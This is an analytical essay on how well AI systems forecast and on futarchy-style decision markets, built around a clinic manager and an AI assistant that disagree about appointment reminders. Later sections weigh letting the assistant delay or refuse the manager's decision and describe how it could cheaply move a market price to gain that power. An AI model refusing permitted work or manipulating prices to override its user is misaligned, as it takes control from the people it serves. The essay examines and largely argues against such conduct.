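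Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and does the same for the ten bots with the best results on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the Pros is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. If the bot team gives 65% to an event that happens and the Pros give it 80%, the bot team scores about −21.

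| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the Pros led by 0.26 points a question, about the difference between giving 80% and 80.2% to something that happens. The lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). But that p-value implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so either side could have a real advantage too small for the test to detect.

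Four individual Pros still beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't match the best human forecasters.

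These results describe systems built for forecasting, not the assistant that a clinic would normally use. Metaculus built its own bots by giving well-known models a simple prompt and a news summary, and none of them reached the top ten in the spring. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good supporting software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Prize-winning bots also used more separate research sources, averaging about 1.7, while the others averaged one.

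### Against markets with real money

Bridgewater, an investment firm, built a forecasting system and tested it against busier markets than most of those in ForecastBench. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising agent looks for points where they disagree and searches further to settle them. Finally, a formula moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge, forecasting 60%, for instance, when the evidence supports 85%.

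The system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench's 2024 questions. The researchers then took 322 contracts on politics, economics and technology from a popular prediction market, each with a trading volume of at least 5,000, and had the system forecast each one on five dates. Its Brier score on these 1,610 forecasts was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. A combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the market's prices didn't fully reflect.

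The researchers also tested how much searching the news and seeing the price each contributed to accuracy on 76 market questions from ForecastBench. Many of the prices there come from sites that don't use real money. The table gives Brier scores.

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| The price on its own | | 0.096 |

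The model's adjustments made the market price less accurate when it couldn't search. With search, its forecasts beat the price without seeing it, and improved further when the model was shown the price. The sample is small, and because the events had already happened, a few search results revealed later news (the researchers estimate 1.65%). Still, this system beat the prices on ForecastBench's questions and lost to those in busy markets, which suggests that whether to believe an AI over a market depends a great deal on the market.

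Some developers say they have made large trading profits with their systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one founder described turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The blogger believes them, but both figures come from the founders themselves, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

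If the accounts are true, they conflict with the other evidence less than they seem to, because an AI trader can make money without forecasting better than the best people. It can check hundreds of small markets a week for mistakes that no person has bothered to correct. The founder with the $2 million didn't expect to repeat that result, having already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and facing competition from similar systems.

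This gives the clinic a reason to take the assistant seriously when it disagrees with a market price based on a few trades. But the successful systems got their advantage largely from searching public news, which doesn't cover the clinic's patients.

### When a second forecast adds something

The manager doesn't have to choose between 40% and 80%. A weighted average of the two may be better than either, even if one source is usually more accurate. If the AI's forecast gets a weight of w and the market's gets 1 − w, the average has a Brier score of

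w × (AI's score) + (1 − w) × (market's score) − w(1 − w) × (gap between the forecasts)².

The last term is the benefit of combining the two forecasts, and it depends only on how far apart they are. The Bridgewater system scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111. With equal weights, their average would beat the market only if the two forecasts typically differed by at least 17 percentage points. If the AI's forecast had a weight of 20%, a typical gap of 14 points would be enough. Averaging in the forecasts of an AI system that is a little worse than the market can therefore improve on the market's forecasts, if the two are often far apart.

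If the AI has simply read the market price, its forecast matches the price and adds nothing to it. Suppose the assistant looks up the market and lowers its forecast from 80% to 42%. The manager may think that two sources now agree on about 40%, when the AI's forecast is mostly copied from the market. In a real test of interest-rate forecasts by the *Financial Times*, described by Good Judgment, the AI system was as accurate as the market, but according to its explanation for one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers."

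The market price can also reflect the assistant's own forecast. If the assistant's trades push the price to 80 cents and nobody trades afterward, that price doesn't confirm the forecast.

The assistant should record a forecast before it sees the market price, so that the two sources stay separate. Alur and colleagues did this by blocking their system's access to prediction market sites. The assistant can then make a second forecast after seeing the price, and the clinic can score both forecasts over many questions. If the second forecasts are no more accurate than the price, the assistant adds nothing to the market, though its first forecasts may still be useful on questions that have no market.

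The manager has a reason to write down a forecast too. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from the thinking it requires, which a person skips by asking a machine for a number. He cites research by Tetlock and colleagues which found that participants in forecasting tournaments tended to become less politically polarized. A manager who has worked out why the answer might be 30% is better prepared to find where the assistant disagrees.

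### When most of the traders are AI systems

AI forecasts can be cheap. Astral Codex Ten's author asked one company's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read 212 sources and gave a 7% probability in five minutes, for $8. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. At $8 a forecast, a clinic could fill its prediction market with AI traders that would look like a crowd.

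Large teams of bots have not forecast better than small ones. Wilson reports that in the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, while the top ten scored −0.3. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. Metaculus thinks the larger teams did worse mainly because the extra bots were less skilled.

Even equally skilled traders help less if they make the same mistakes. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, their average is as accurate as that of

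n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. However many join, this number can't exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 10 traders are worth | 100 traders are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI traders in a market like the clinic's. Kota's judging experiment, in which one model repeated another's error at least 63% of the time, suggests it could be high. If so, the manager would gain more from adding one receptionist who has talked to patients than from adding another 90 bots.

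The formula covers errors that vary from question to question. If every forecaster leans the same way, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, found signs of such a shared bias when they tested 24 models on simulated worlds. They paused a simulation, gave the models a report on its state and asked what would happen next. They then replayed the simulation 1,000 times from that point to find the true probabilities.

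In one test, the models forecast quantities in a strategy game 150 turns ahead and gave a value that each quantity should exceed at most 25% of the time. On average, the quantities exceeded it 56% of the time. The models made the same mistake with historical US measles cases. In a city-building game, every model overestimated the chances of rare events, with average forecasts of 5% to 30% for events that happened 1.5% of the time. (This comparison is a little harsh, because the researchers picked these events knowing that their true chances were low, and any uncertain forecaster would tend to guess too high.)

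An early mistake could also persist in a market of similar models. If the first AI trader misreads the clinic's records and moves the price to 80 cents, later ones may assume that someone has better information and leave the price there. The price would then be stable and many traders would seem to agree on it, even though it came from one misreading. A person who knew better might not have enough money to correct it. The clinic can reduce this risk by capping the total that AI systems may stake and by collecting their forecasts before the market opens.

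### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Most of this evidence concerns unconditional questions about what will happen. The clinic needs two conditional forecasts, one for text messages and one for phone calls, and AI systems have a weaker record on conditional forecasts.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems sometimes seemed to misunderstand what a conditional question is. Experts at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement, and that AI systems were probably still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. The experts wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. A new test is under way.

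Simulated worlds suit such questions because researchers can replay the same situation with and without a change. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues asked the models for the probability of an event, then revealed something that would happen later in the game and asked again. When the new fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the adjustments were often too large or too small, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

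No model did better than a simple rule that ignored the new fact and used how often the event happened in other games as its forecast. But most of the models' error came from misjudging the event's original probability. Someone who knew that probability exactly and ignored the new fact would have had an average squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.119 for the models. So the experiment shows that the models failed to make good use of the new fact, but not how they would do on a subject they understood better.

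AI models did better at forecasting a simulated epidemic. They were given a description of a disease spreading among 5,000 people, told that a quarter, half or nine-tenths of them would receive a vaccine on day 21, and asked how many new infections would follow. All 23 models in the comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models were generally more accurate. Without vaccination, though, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations. The models ran at their lowest available reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning.

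The clinic's question resembles the epidemic in that the manager would be changing something on purpose. But the models had a figure for the vaccine's effect, a 95% cut in the chance of infection per exposure, and nobody can tell the assistant how much less reliable a text message is than a phone call. The wording of the question matters too. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide from a company that sells AI forecasts, distinguishes between what will happen if the world turns out a certain way and if the user makes a certain choice, and offers a separate tool for each. Alexander knows of no studies of how well AI systems answer the second kind of question.

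The manager can run a small test before relying on the assistant's 80%. Some clinics that faced the same choice switched to text messages, and others kept their phone calls. The manager could give the assistant each clinic's records up to the day of the decision and ask for a forecast under each option. The manager could then use the clinic's later records to score the forecast for the option it chose, but not the other forecast. With 20 clinics that switched and 20 that didn't, the manager would get a rough idea of whether the assistant expects too much trouble from text messages, too little from phone calls, or both.

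## Futarchy: letting the market choose the action

In futarchy, a government would use the prices in decision markets to choose its policies, much as the clinic could use them to choose its reminder system. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson explains why finding the people who know most about policy and putting them in charge wouldn't be enough. They might serve themselves, and others would soon know more than they do. With a market, nobody has to pick the experts, because anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it.

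### Hanson's rule

Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and independent agencies would calculate it afterward. Hanson calls the measure GDP+, because it could start from gross domestic product and add things like leisure, lifespan and the state of the environment. A very simple version would average the square root of GDP over all future years, with each year counting a few percent less than the one before.

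Traders would bet on this measure with a contract that pays in proportion to it. If GDP+ is 0.127, for example, each contract pays 0.127 shares of a stock index fund. Hanson suggests fund shares or inflation-indexed bonds instead of cash because the bets may last for decades.

Anyone who pays a fee could propose a policy, and each proposal would get two markets in the contract. Trades in one market count only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't, so the two prices estimate national welfare with and without the policy. If the "adopted" price is clearly higher, the policy becomes law. Everyone who traded in the "not adopted" market gets their money back, and those in the "adopted" market wait for the agencies to publish their figures.

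Hanson's sample rule defines "clearly" as a gap between the two prices that averages at least twice the bid-ask spread in either market, in each of two consecutive weeks. The bid-ask spread is the difference between the highest price anyone offers to pay and the lowest anyone will accept. Proposers pay a sample fee of $100,000 and get back ten times that if the policy passes. Hanson's quicker rule for firing a company's chief executive requires the board to act if, for 90% of the last week of a quarter, buyers in the "fired" market offer more for the company's stock than sellers in the "kept" market ask. In *Futarchy Details*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson prefers a statistical test of whether the gap could be due to chance.

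A policy also fails if a second pair of prices shows that traders clearly expect it to lower welfare, as representatives will define welfare a year later. This guards against mistakes in the measure. Suppose GDP+ accidentally leaves out river pollution, and traders favor a subsidy for factories that would poison the rivers. Someone who notices the omission can bet that representatives will add pollution to the measure within a year. If other traders agree, the subsidy doesn't become law.

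Hanson also describes weaker forms. The prices could just advise officials. In another version of the paper, legislators pass bills as they do now, but a bill can't become law if traders clearly expect it to reduce welfare. A central bank could also use markets only to set interest rates. Each week, three markets would forecast a score for the economy over the next ten years, each assuming a different choice: rates go up one step, go down one step or stay the same. The bank would change its rate only if the "up" or "down" price stayed above the "same" price all week.

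### The clinic's two contracts

The clinic needs two contracts that each pay $1 if the missed-appointment rate exceeds 12% over the next 90 days. The text contract counts only if the clinic switches to text messages, and the call contract counts only if it keeps its phone calls. A lower price is better because the contracts pay out on a bad outcome.

Choosing the option with the lower price would ignore the $6,000 of staff time that text messages save. If passing 12% would do $20,000 of harm, that saving justifies the switch as long as text messages raise the chance of passing 12% by less than 30 percentage points. To allow for noise in the prices, the manager might agree to switch only if the text contract's average price is less than 25 cents above the call contract's in each of the two weeks before a fixed date.

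| Text contract | Call contract | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 cents | 22 cents | 20 cents | Switch |
| 50 cents | 22 cents | 28 cents | Keep calls |
| 78 cents | 22 cents | 56 cents | Keep calls |

In the middle row, text messages look slightly better on the manager's own figures, but not by enough to be sure, so the clinic keeps making calls. Someone who bought ten text contracts for $5.00 gets the $5.00 back. Someone who bought ten call contracts for $2.20 receives $10 if the rate exceeds 12% and nothing if it doesn't.

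Traders can use the same money in both markets. The clinic can exchange each dollar for two vouchers, one worth $1 if the clinic switches and one worth $1 if it keeps the calls. A trader can bet each voucher in its own market. Only one voucher in each pair will be worth anything, so the clinic never owes more than it took in.

### Hanson's answers to objections

Hanson responds to 33 objections in his paper. Some of the most serious are about how welfare is measured. Traders would favor any policy that raised measured welfare, even one that exploited errors in the measure. Hanson cites the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded by the ton and produced a few enormous nails. He replies that businesses manage similar problems whenever they tie pay to performance, and that any policy based on a crude measure carries the same risk. Having several agencies measure welfare separately and using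 the median result could make cheating harder.

The measure might also omit things that are hard to quantify. Hanson would include even rough figures for these, such as independent commissions' rankings of city centers by beauty. But this doesn't help with values that nobody has thought to include, which is why the delayed veto matters.

Another objection is that most decisions, such as whether to build one stadium, have effects on national welfare that are too small for traders to detect. Traders could instead approve a general policy for stadiums, under which traders in other markets would judge each one by its profits or its effect on the region. They could also use the original decision rule to approve a looser one. For example, if the original rule required a price gap to last a year, the new one could require only a week.

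Hanson's reply to the worry about small markets is less convincing for a clinic. He says that if nobody trades, the worst result is that a good change doesn't happen. He also argues that a market that controls an important policy won't stay small, because people who want to influence the decision will trade in it, and others will trade against them for profit. That is plausible for a national tax but much less so for appointment reminders, where the only people who care may be the manager, the receptionists and the company selling the messaging system.

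The table gives his answers to some other objections.

| Objection | Hanson's answer |
|---|---|
| The rich would have more influence. | They lose money if they trade without better information, and the rules can cap how much anyone may bet. |
| A good but unpopular proposal never passes, so its supporters never win their bets. | Supporters can try it on a small scale first. Other political systems have the same problem. |
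| Markets might approve violations of basic rights. | Courts can strike down such policies, and the welfare measure can count violations as a large loss. |
| Nobody can collect a bet if the policy destroys the world. | The measure can subtract for disasters that the country risked but escaped. |
| The military needs secrecy. | Traders can approve a system in which officials make military decisions in private. |
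| Considering each proposal takes up everyone's time. | A fee limits the number of proposals. |

In the later post, Hanson proposes replacing the fee with an auction for a limited number of proposal slots, and paying successful proposers perhaps a third of the market's estimate of the value their idea will add.

The post also describes a problem that Hanson hasn't solved. Suppose an organization has $100 of invested capital and judges proposals by how much capital it will attract. Someone offers to invest $1 more in return for 60% of the ownership. The total rises to $101, so traders should favor the proposal if it has no other effects, but the original owners' share falls from $100 to $40.40. Such deals might scare off future investors, which would give traders a reason to reject them, but Hanson isn't confident of this. He suggests letting early decisions forbid certain kinds of later proposals,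 as a constitution does.

### Organizations run by token prices

Most real trials of futarchy have been in decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which manage shared funds through software on a blockchain. A DAO's token holders usually make decisions by voting. *An Introduction to Futarchy* (Ethereum Foundation, 2014) proposed that DAOs use futarchy instead. DAOs are well suited to it because software can carry out the decision and refund the void trades automatically.

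MetaDAO, the best-known example, has run decision markets since November 2023. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO* reports that 14 organizations have used them to decide 96 proposals. Traders buy and sell the organization's token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, trading usually lasts three days, and a proposal passes if the token's average price is at least 3% higher in the pass market than in the fail market. A proposal to build a product called Futard.io failed this test.

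Delphi Digital also explains why futarchy compares the pass price with a fail price rather than with the token's ordinary price. Suppose a proposal would raise the value of a token from $1.00 to $1.10, and traders think it has a 90% chance of passing. The token's ordinary price will be about 0.9 × $1.10 + 0.1 × $1.00 = $1.09. The pass price of $1.10 is only about 1% above that, although the proposal would raise the token's value by 10%. For the same reason, the clinic can't judge text messages by comparing the text contract with an ordinary forecast of missed appointments.

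MetaDAO's markets avoid two of the clinic's difficulties. Someone who buys a token in the pass market keeps it if the proposal passes, so nobody has to rule on an outcome. The organization doesn't need a separate subsidy to attract traders, because its token already has a market. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* describes a system that moves part of the money for ordinary trading into the decision markets when a proposal opens. A clinic has no token, and its patients wouldn't want it to judge reminders by their effect on a share price.

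According to Bankless' *The beauty of futarchy*, anyone can propose a plan without approval, for a small fee that discourages spam. But adoption has been limited. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* notes that well-known projects such as Jito and Drift kept conventional voting alongside futarchy, and that MetaDAO's founder had underestimated how hard futarchy would be for people to learn.

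The 96 proposals show that organizations can run decision markets and follow their results. We can't tell from them whether the markets made better decisions than a vote would have, because nobody can observe what a token would have been worth after the opposite decision.

### Traders against a grants council

Optimism, which oversees a group of linked blockchains, compared the two methods in 2025 by having a decision market and its usual Grants Council each pick five projects from the same list of 22. The aim was to find the projects whose users' deposits on those blockchains would grow most over 84 days. Each selected project was to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens.

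Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The traders and the council agreed on two projects. Total deposits grew by about $32.5 million more at the projects the traders chose than at those the council chose.

The traders' lead came mainly from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The traders also chose the worst performer of the projects either side selected. With only three projects on each side, the result could easily be luck.

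The traders expected deposits at their five projects to grow by about $239 million in total, but they grew by only about $31 million. They predicted $59 million for Rocket Pool, where deposits stayed at zero, apparently because people had misunderstood which deposits would count. Optimism suspects that play money encouraged inflated forecasts, since traders lost nothing real by being wrong. People connected with a project also had a reason to push up its forecast, because a higher forecast could win it a grant.

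Forecasts can be much too high and still be useful for choosing projects. If traders overestimate every project by $40 million, the ranking stays the same. The clinic's rule depends on the gap between two prices, so an equal error in both cancels out. But under a rule such as "fund every project that should grow by at least $35 million", the same overestimate could get projects funded that fall short of the threshold.

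A reply from the council's side called the comparison unfair. The council normally examines detailed applications, but this time it had little more than a list of names, and some members left part of their ballots blank. The reply suggested comparing the traders with a random selection instead. Optimism answered that it had advised the council to follow its usual process.

*Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes a trial at Filecoin, a data-storage network, in which traders instead predicted which projects would end up in the top or bottom 10% for funding. Such markets can show whether traders anticipate a funding decision, but not whether the decision is good.

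### Choosing research projects

In September 2025, the AI safety startup Geodesic announced it would use decision markets on Manifold to choose projects for MARS, a program in Cambridge, England, that trains people in AI safety research. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* lists nine proposals in three groups, each with its own mentors. One proposal would test whether a model that only pretends to accept its training keeps its original goals, and another would build a public set of tasks for studying how AI systems might sabotage research. Geodesic planned to run the project with the best forecast in each group and cancel the trades on the other six.

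Research has no equivalent of a token price, so traders forecast several results for each project. These included whether the project would lead to a LessWrong post with at least 50 upvotes, whether it would produce a paper within nine months, and, if so, whether a leading conference would accept the paper. Geodesic would then average the forecasts.

Averaging can lead to odd choices because several of the questions are conditional. Suppose project A has a 50% chance of producing a paper and, if it does, a 50% chance that a leading conference accepts it. For project B, the figures are 10% and 90%. Both average 50% on these two questions, but A has a 25% chance of an accepted paper and B only 9%. Multiplying the two forecasts would have avoided this.

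A commenter worried that upvotes would become a target and encourage people to write for popularity. Geodesic answered that it was using upvotes only as a measure, for a small set of ideas, and that it had included several results so that no single one would dominate.

The experiment can test the forecasts for the three chosen projects, although some results may not be known until 2027. It can't show whether the six rejected projects would have done better, a limitation it shares with MetaDAO's record. The mentors could trade on their own projects, which brings in the people who know most about them but also lets those people influence the choice.

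### Betting on one person's experiments

Another set of Manifold markets let people bet on how various habits and supplements would affect the blogger who ran the markets. The plan in *Please bet on my quantified self decision markets* was to open markets on many possible trials, run the most promising trial and another chosen at random, and cancel the markets on the rest.

One of the trials tested whether vitamin D helped the blogger concentrate during meditation. It compared 25 days on vitamin D with 25 on sugar pills, and the blogger didn't know which was which. *By How Much Does Vitamin D₃ Improve Meditative Absorption* shows that traders gave a 39% chance to a negative effect, 41% to a very small improvement and the rest to larger ones. The trial measured a negative effect.

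*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* (niplav and Claude+, 2024) reports a log score of −0.333 for the vitamin D market and −0.326 for a market on a method of working in timed sessions. It compares these with −0.69, the score for answering 50% to everything. That comparison is too generous to the vitamin D market, because its score is an average over five possible ranges of the effect, only one of which could be right. Someone who knew nothing would give each range 20% and score −0.50. The market still did better than that, but by a smaller margin.

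The 0.836 bits of evidence in the title would multiply the odds in favor of futarchy by about 1.8. However, the blogger admits to choosing the statistical assumptions partly to get a positive result, so even this modest figure is too high to take seriously. Two forecasts couldn't show much anyway, and they don't show whether the traders' favorite trials were more worthwhile than the ones they ranked lower. One clear strength of the design is that the blogger took vitamin D on randomly chosen days, so the trial measured the effect of the pill itself. Neither MetaDAO nor Optimism could measure the effect of its decisions that way.

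### A price that informs

None of these trials involved a dispute between an AI assistant and its user. Hanson's closest example is the company that lets a market remove its chief executive, but there the owners bind someone who works for them. Letting a market price overrule the clinic's manager would bind the person in charge because of an objection from an assistant that is supposed to work for that manager.

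When the market price is only advisory, the manager still makes the decision. The manager may know things the traders don't, or care about things the contracts leave out, such as a receptionist who will quit if the phone calls continue.

The drawback is that the manager can ignore the market price. Hanson cites case studies in which governments used academic experts mainly to justify policies they had already chosen. A manager could likewise quote the price when it supports their plan and otherwise dismiss the market as too small. Requiring managers to write down their reasons for going against the price would make this harder, and people could check the record over time to see whether those reasons were good.

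Advisory prices are also harder to interpret. If traders think the manager knows more than they do, the text contract's price will partly reflect what a decision to switch would reveal about what the manager knows, which can cause decision selection bias. The Overcoming Bias post *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* recommends letting insiders trade and announcing when the decision will happen. Hanson's paper also suggests letting the prices decide, though *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that this doesn't solve the problem.

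### A price that lets the assistant wait or refuse

The assistant could instead have permission to delay the switch, or to refuse to help with it, if the prices are clearly against switching. Like Hanson's veto, this could only preserve the current system, not force the manager to adopt a new one.

Delaying is much easier to justify than refusing. Suppose the chance of passing 12% is 20% with phone calls, while for text messages the market's estimate is 80% and the manager's is 30%. If passing 12% causes $20,000 of harm and switching to text messages saves $6,000, the switch loses the clinic $6,000 on average if the market is right and gains it $4,000 if the manager is right. A refusal that actually stopped the switch would therefore be worthwhile only if the market had more than a 40% chance of being right.

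A two-week delay costs far less. If the manager is right, the clinic loses 14/90 of the $4,000 gain, or about $620. If the market is right and the delay persuades the manager to cancel, the clinic avoids the $6,000 loss. The delay pays for itself on average if the chance of avoiding that loss is at least about one in ten. The assistant could use the time to show the manager the prices and the traders' reasons, then do whatever the manager decides.

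The case for refusing is stronger when the harm falls on other people, because patients who miss a cancer check never agreed to the manager's risk. A market price adds little to that case. The assistant should object if the switch would seriously endanger patients, whatever the traders think. If it wouldn't, a price of 55 cents in a small market is a poor reason for the assistant to stop doing its job. Refusing may also achieve little, since the manager can usually send the messages without the assistant.

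### A price that overrides the user

A binding price prevents the manager from finding new excuses after an unwelcome result, and it gives people a reason to trade, since their forecasts will affect what happens. But any flaw in the contracts also becomes a flaw in the decision, because the manager can no longer correct for what they leave out, such as elderly patients or the receptionist's resignation.

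Agreeing to the rule in advance doesn't fully solve this. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that a handful of people may determine the form of a decision market and the values built into it, even when members approve it in a routine vote. An assistant that drafts the clinic's contracts may have the same influence. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that binding markets on token prices need human reviewers to keep out abusive proposals, and that these reviewers must be trusted not to abuse their own power.

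So an override seems acceptable only if the user has chosen it for a particular decision, understands the contracts and can reverse the result. Even then, the clinic could borrow Hanson's delayed veto and let the manager cancel the decision if the contracts turn out to have left out something important. The manager should have to name the omission in writing, or the promise to follow the prices would mean very little.

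### The assistant's hand on the price

Any power that depends on the price gives the assistant a reason to move the price. Suppose the text contract is at 45 cents and the call contract at 22 cents, so the gap is 23 cents and the clinic would switch. In a market that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = 100, the assistant can raise the text contract to 55 cents by spending about $20. If nobody trades the price back down, the gap becomes 33 cents and the clinic keeps its phone calls. Because the clinic didn't switch, the text contracts are void and the assistant gets its $20 back.

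An assistant with good intentions would make the same trade if it wrongly believed its 80% forecast. It would then be using its own opinion to win permission to act on that opinion.

In Hanson's company example, the chief executive may trade, but only under his own name and with his pay made public, so that other traders can allow for his interests. The clinic could also label every trade by the assistant and by other copies of the same model. It would be safer to bar the assistant and its copies from any market that gives the assistant extra powers. The assistant could still publish its forecast and evidence before trading starts, so the other traders could use them.

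The case for making the assistant follow the price is stronger. If the gap stays below 25 cents, the assistant could be required to drop its objection and help with the switch. The manager would lose no authority, and the assistant would have to stop repeating the objection. But the obligation should cover only the question that the traders answered. If the messaging system would send patients' test results to the wrong phones, the assistant should still raise that problem, even if the price on missed appointments is low.

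## Whether conditional prices show what an action would cause

The text contract's price can be misleading even if nobody tries to influence the clinic's decision and every trader is honest and well informed. The price estimates the chance of passing 12% in the cases where the clinic ends up switching to text messages. The manager needs to know what the chance would be as a result of switching, which may be much higher or lower.

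### Switching only on good news

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the messaging system won't work properly with the clinic's software. The chance of passing 12% is 30% if the system works and 90% if it doesn't, so the overall chance would be 60% if the manager switched today. But the manager plans to phone another clinic that has the same software, and will switch only if the system works there.

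Traders who know about this plan will pay only 30 cents for a text contract. If the system doesn't work, the manager will find out and keep the phone calls, and the trades will be void.

| | Chance of passing 12% |
|---|---|
| Switch today | 60% |
| Switch only after good news (the text contract's price) | 30% |
| Keep phone calls | 22% |

A manager who saw prices of 30 and 22 cents and switched to text messages without phoning the other clinic would be making a mistake. The prices suggest that switching raises the chance of passing 12% by eight percentage points. If passing 12% does $20,000 of harm, that rise has an expected cost of $1,600, far less than the $6,000 of staff time that text messages save. But the true rise is 38 points, and its expected cost of $7,600 is more than the savings.

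Hanson calls this error decision selection bias. It occurs when the decision can depend on information that arrives after the price is set. Statisticians write P(A|B) for the probability of A in cases where B happens, and P(A|do(B)) for the probability of A if someone makes B happen. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* points out that conditional markets estimate only P(A|B).

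The bias can also make an option look worse than it is. If the clinic would switch only after two receptionists had quit, the price of the text contract would partly reflect the effects of being short-staffed.

A conditional price, like a correlation in medical data, may not show what an action would cause. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner and richer, and randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), applies the same reasoning to a market on nuclear war. Traders put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Some of that gap may have reflected the danger of the no-fly zone itself, but a declaration would also have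 shown that NATO's leaders were willing to take risks and so might take others.

Asking traders about an outcome that comes after the decision helps a little. If a company decides this month whether to fire its chief executive, and traders forecast what its stock price will be in two years, that price can't have caused the firing. But the two could still have a common cause, such as a new owner who hates the chief executive and plans to ruin the company.

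Evidence from real organizations is limited. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that the bias appeared in Ford's internal markets. In some of these markets, traders bet on whether customers would like a new car feature if Ford tested it. They were much too optimistic about features with low and middling prices, perhaps because they assumed that Ford would test only features with some merit. But Ford later said that it had never shown some of the features to customers, so the results are hard to interpret.

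### Two coins on Manifold

In 2025, Dynomight returned to the subject in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, which includes a thought experiment with two coins. Manifold user Bolton Bailey then turned the thought experiment into a real market with play money. Others had made Dynomight's general point earlier, including the LessWrong user Anders_H in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* in 2015.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Each coin has its own market, in which a contract pays $1 for heads. Twenty-four hours before the markets close, traders learn whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. At the close, Bailey flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market.

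Before the announcement, everyone knows that coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. Yet traders soon bid coin B up to about 90 cents.

They had good reason to. If B is the heads coin, its price will jump after the announcement, Bailey will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If B is the tails coin, its price should collapse, and buyers will get their money back. Suppose someone pays M for the contract, and c is the chance that B's market is cancelled if B is the tails coin. The buyer breaks even when

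M = 0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × c × M, which gives M = 0.59/(1 − 0.41c).

| Chance of a refund if B is the tails coin (c) | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.59 |
| 5% | $0.60 |
| 50% | $0.74 |
| 84% | $0.90 |
| 100% | $1.00 |

A price of 90 cents for B is consistent with traders believing that, if B turned out to be the tails coin, there was an 84% chance its price would end up below A's. They had some reason to doubt that it would, since people on a play-money site might keep buying a worthless contract as a joke. But even a 5% chance of a refund in that case is enough to push B's price slightly above A's.

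Bailey's market would still have led to a sensible choice, because its closing prices reflected the announcement. The 90-cent price would have misled only someone who acted on it before the announcement. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the decision may come before the information. Each day, the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the organizer immediately flips the coin with the higher price. If it is 2, traders learn what kind of coin B is. If it is any other number, nothing happens that day.

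The announcement and the decision are equally likely to come first, so if B is the tails coin, a buyer has a 50% chance of a refund. B should trade at 74 cents until one of them happens. If the decision comes first, the organizer flips B although A is better. That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the organizer would make the same mistake if A landed heads 73% of the time.

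*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, accepts that the coin market gave the wrong signal but compares the problem to gerrymandering, a flaw that good design can limit. It argues that the experiment depends on artificial conditions: traders know the exact odds, they expect an announcement, and a mechanical rule makes the decision. These conditions make the bias easy to measure, but it can occur without them. In the clinic's case, the bias can arise just because the manager might learn something before deciding.

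The newsletter also describes a test with a more favorable result. Manifold traders used decision markets to choose moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat another user 4–3, though a score that close could easily be luck.

### Price, information, decision

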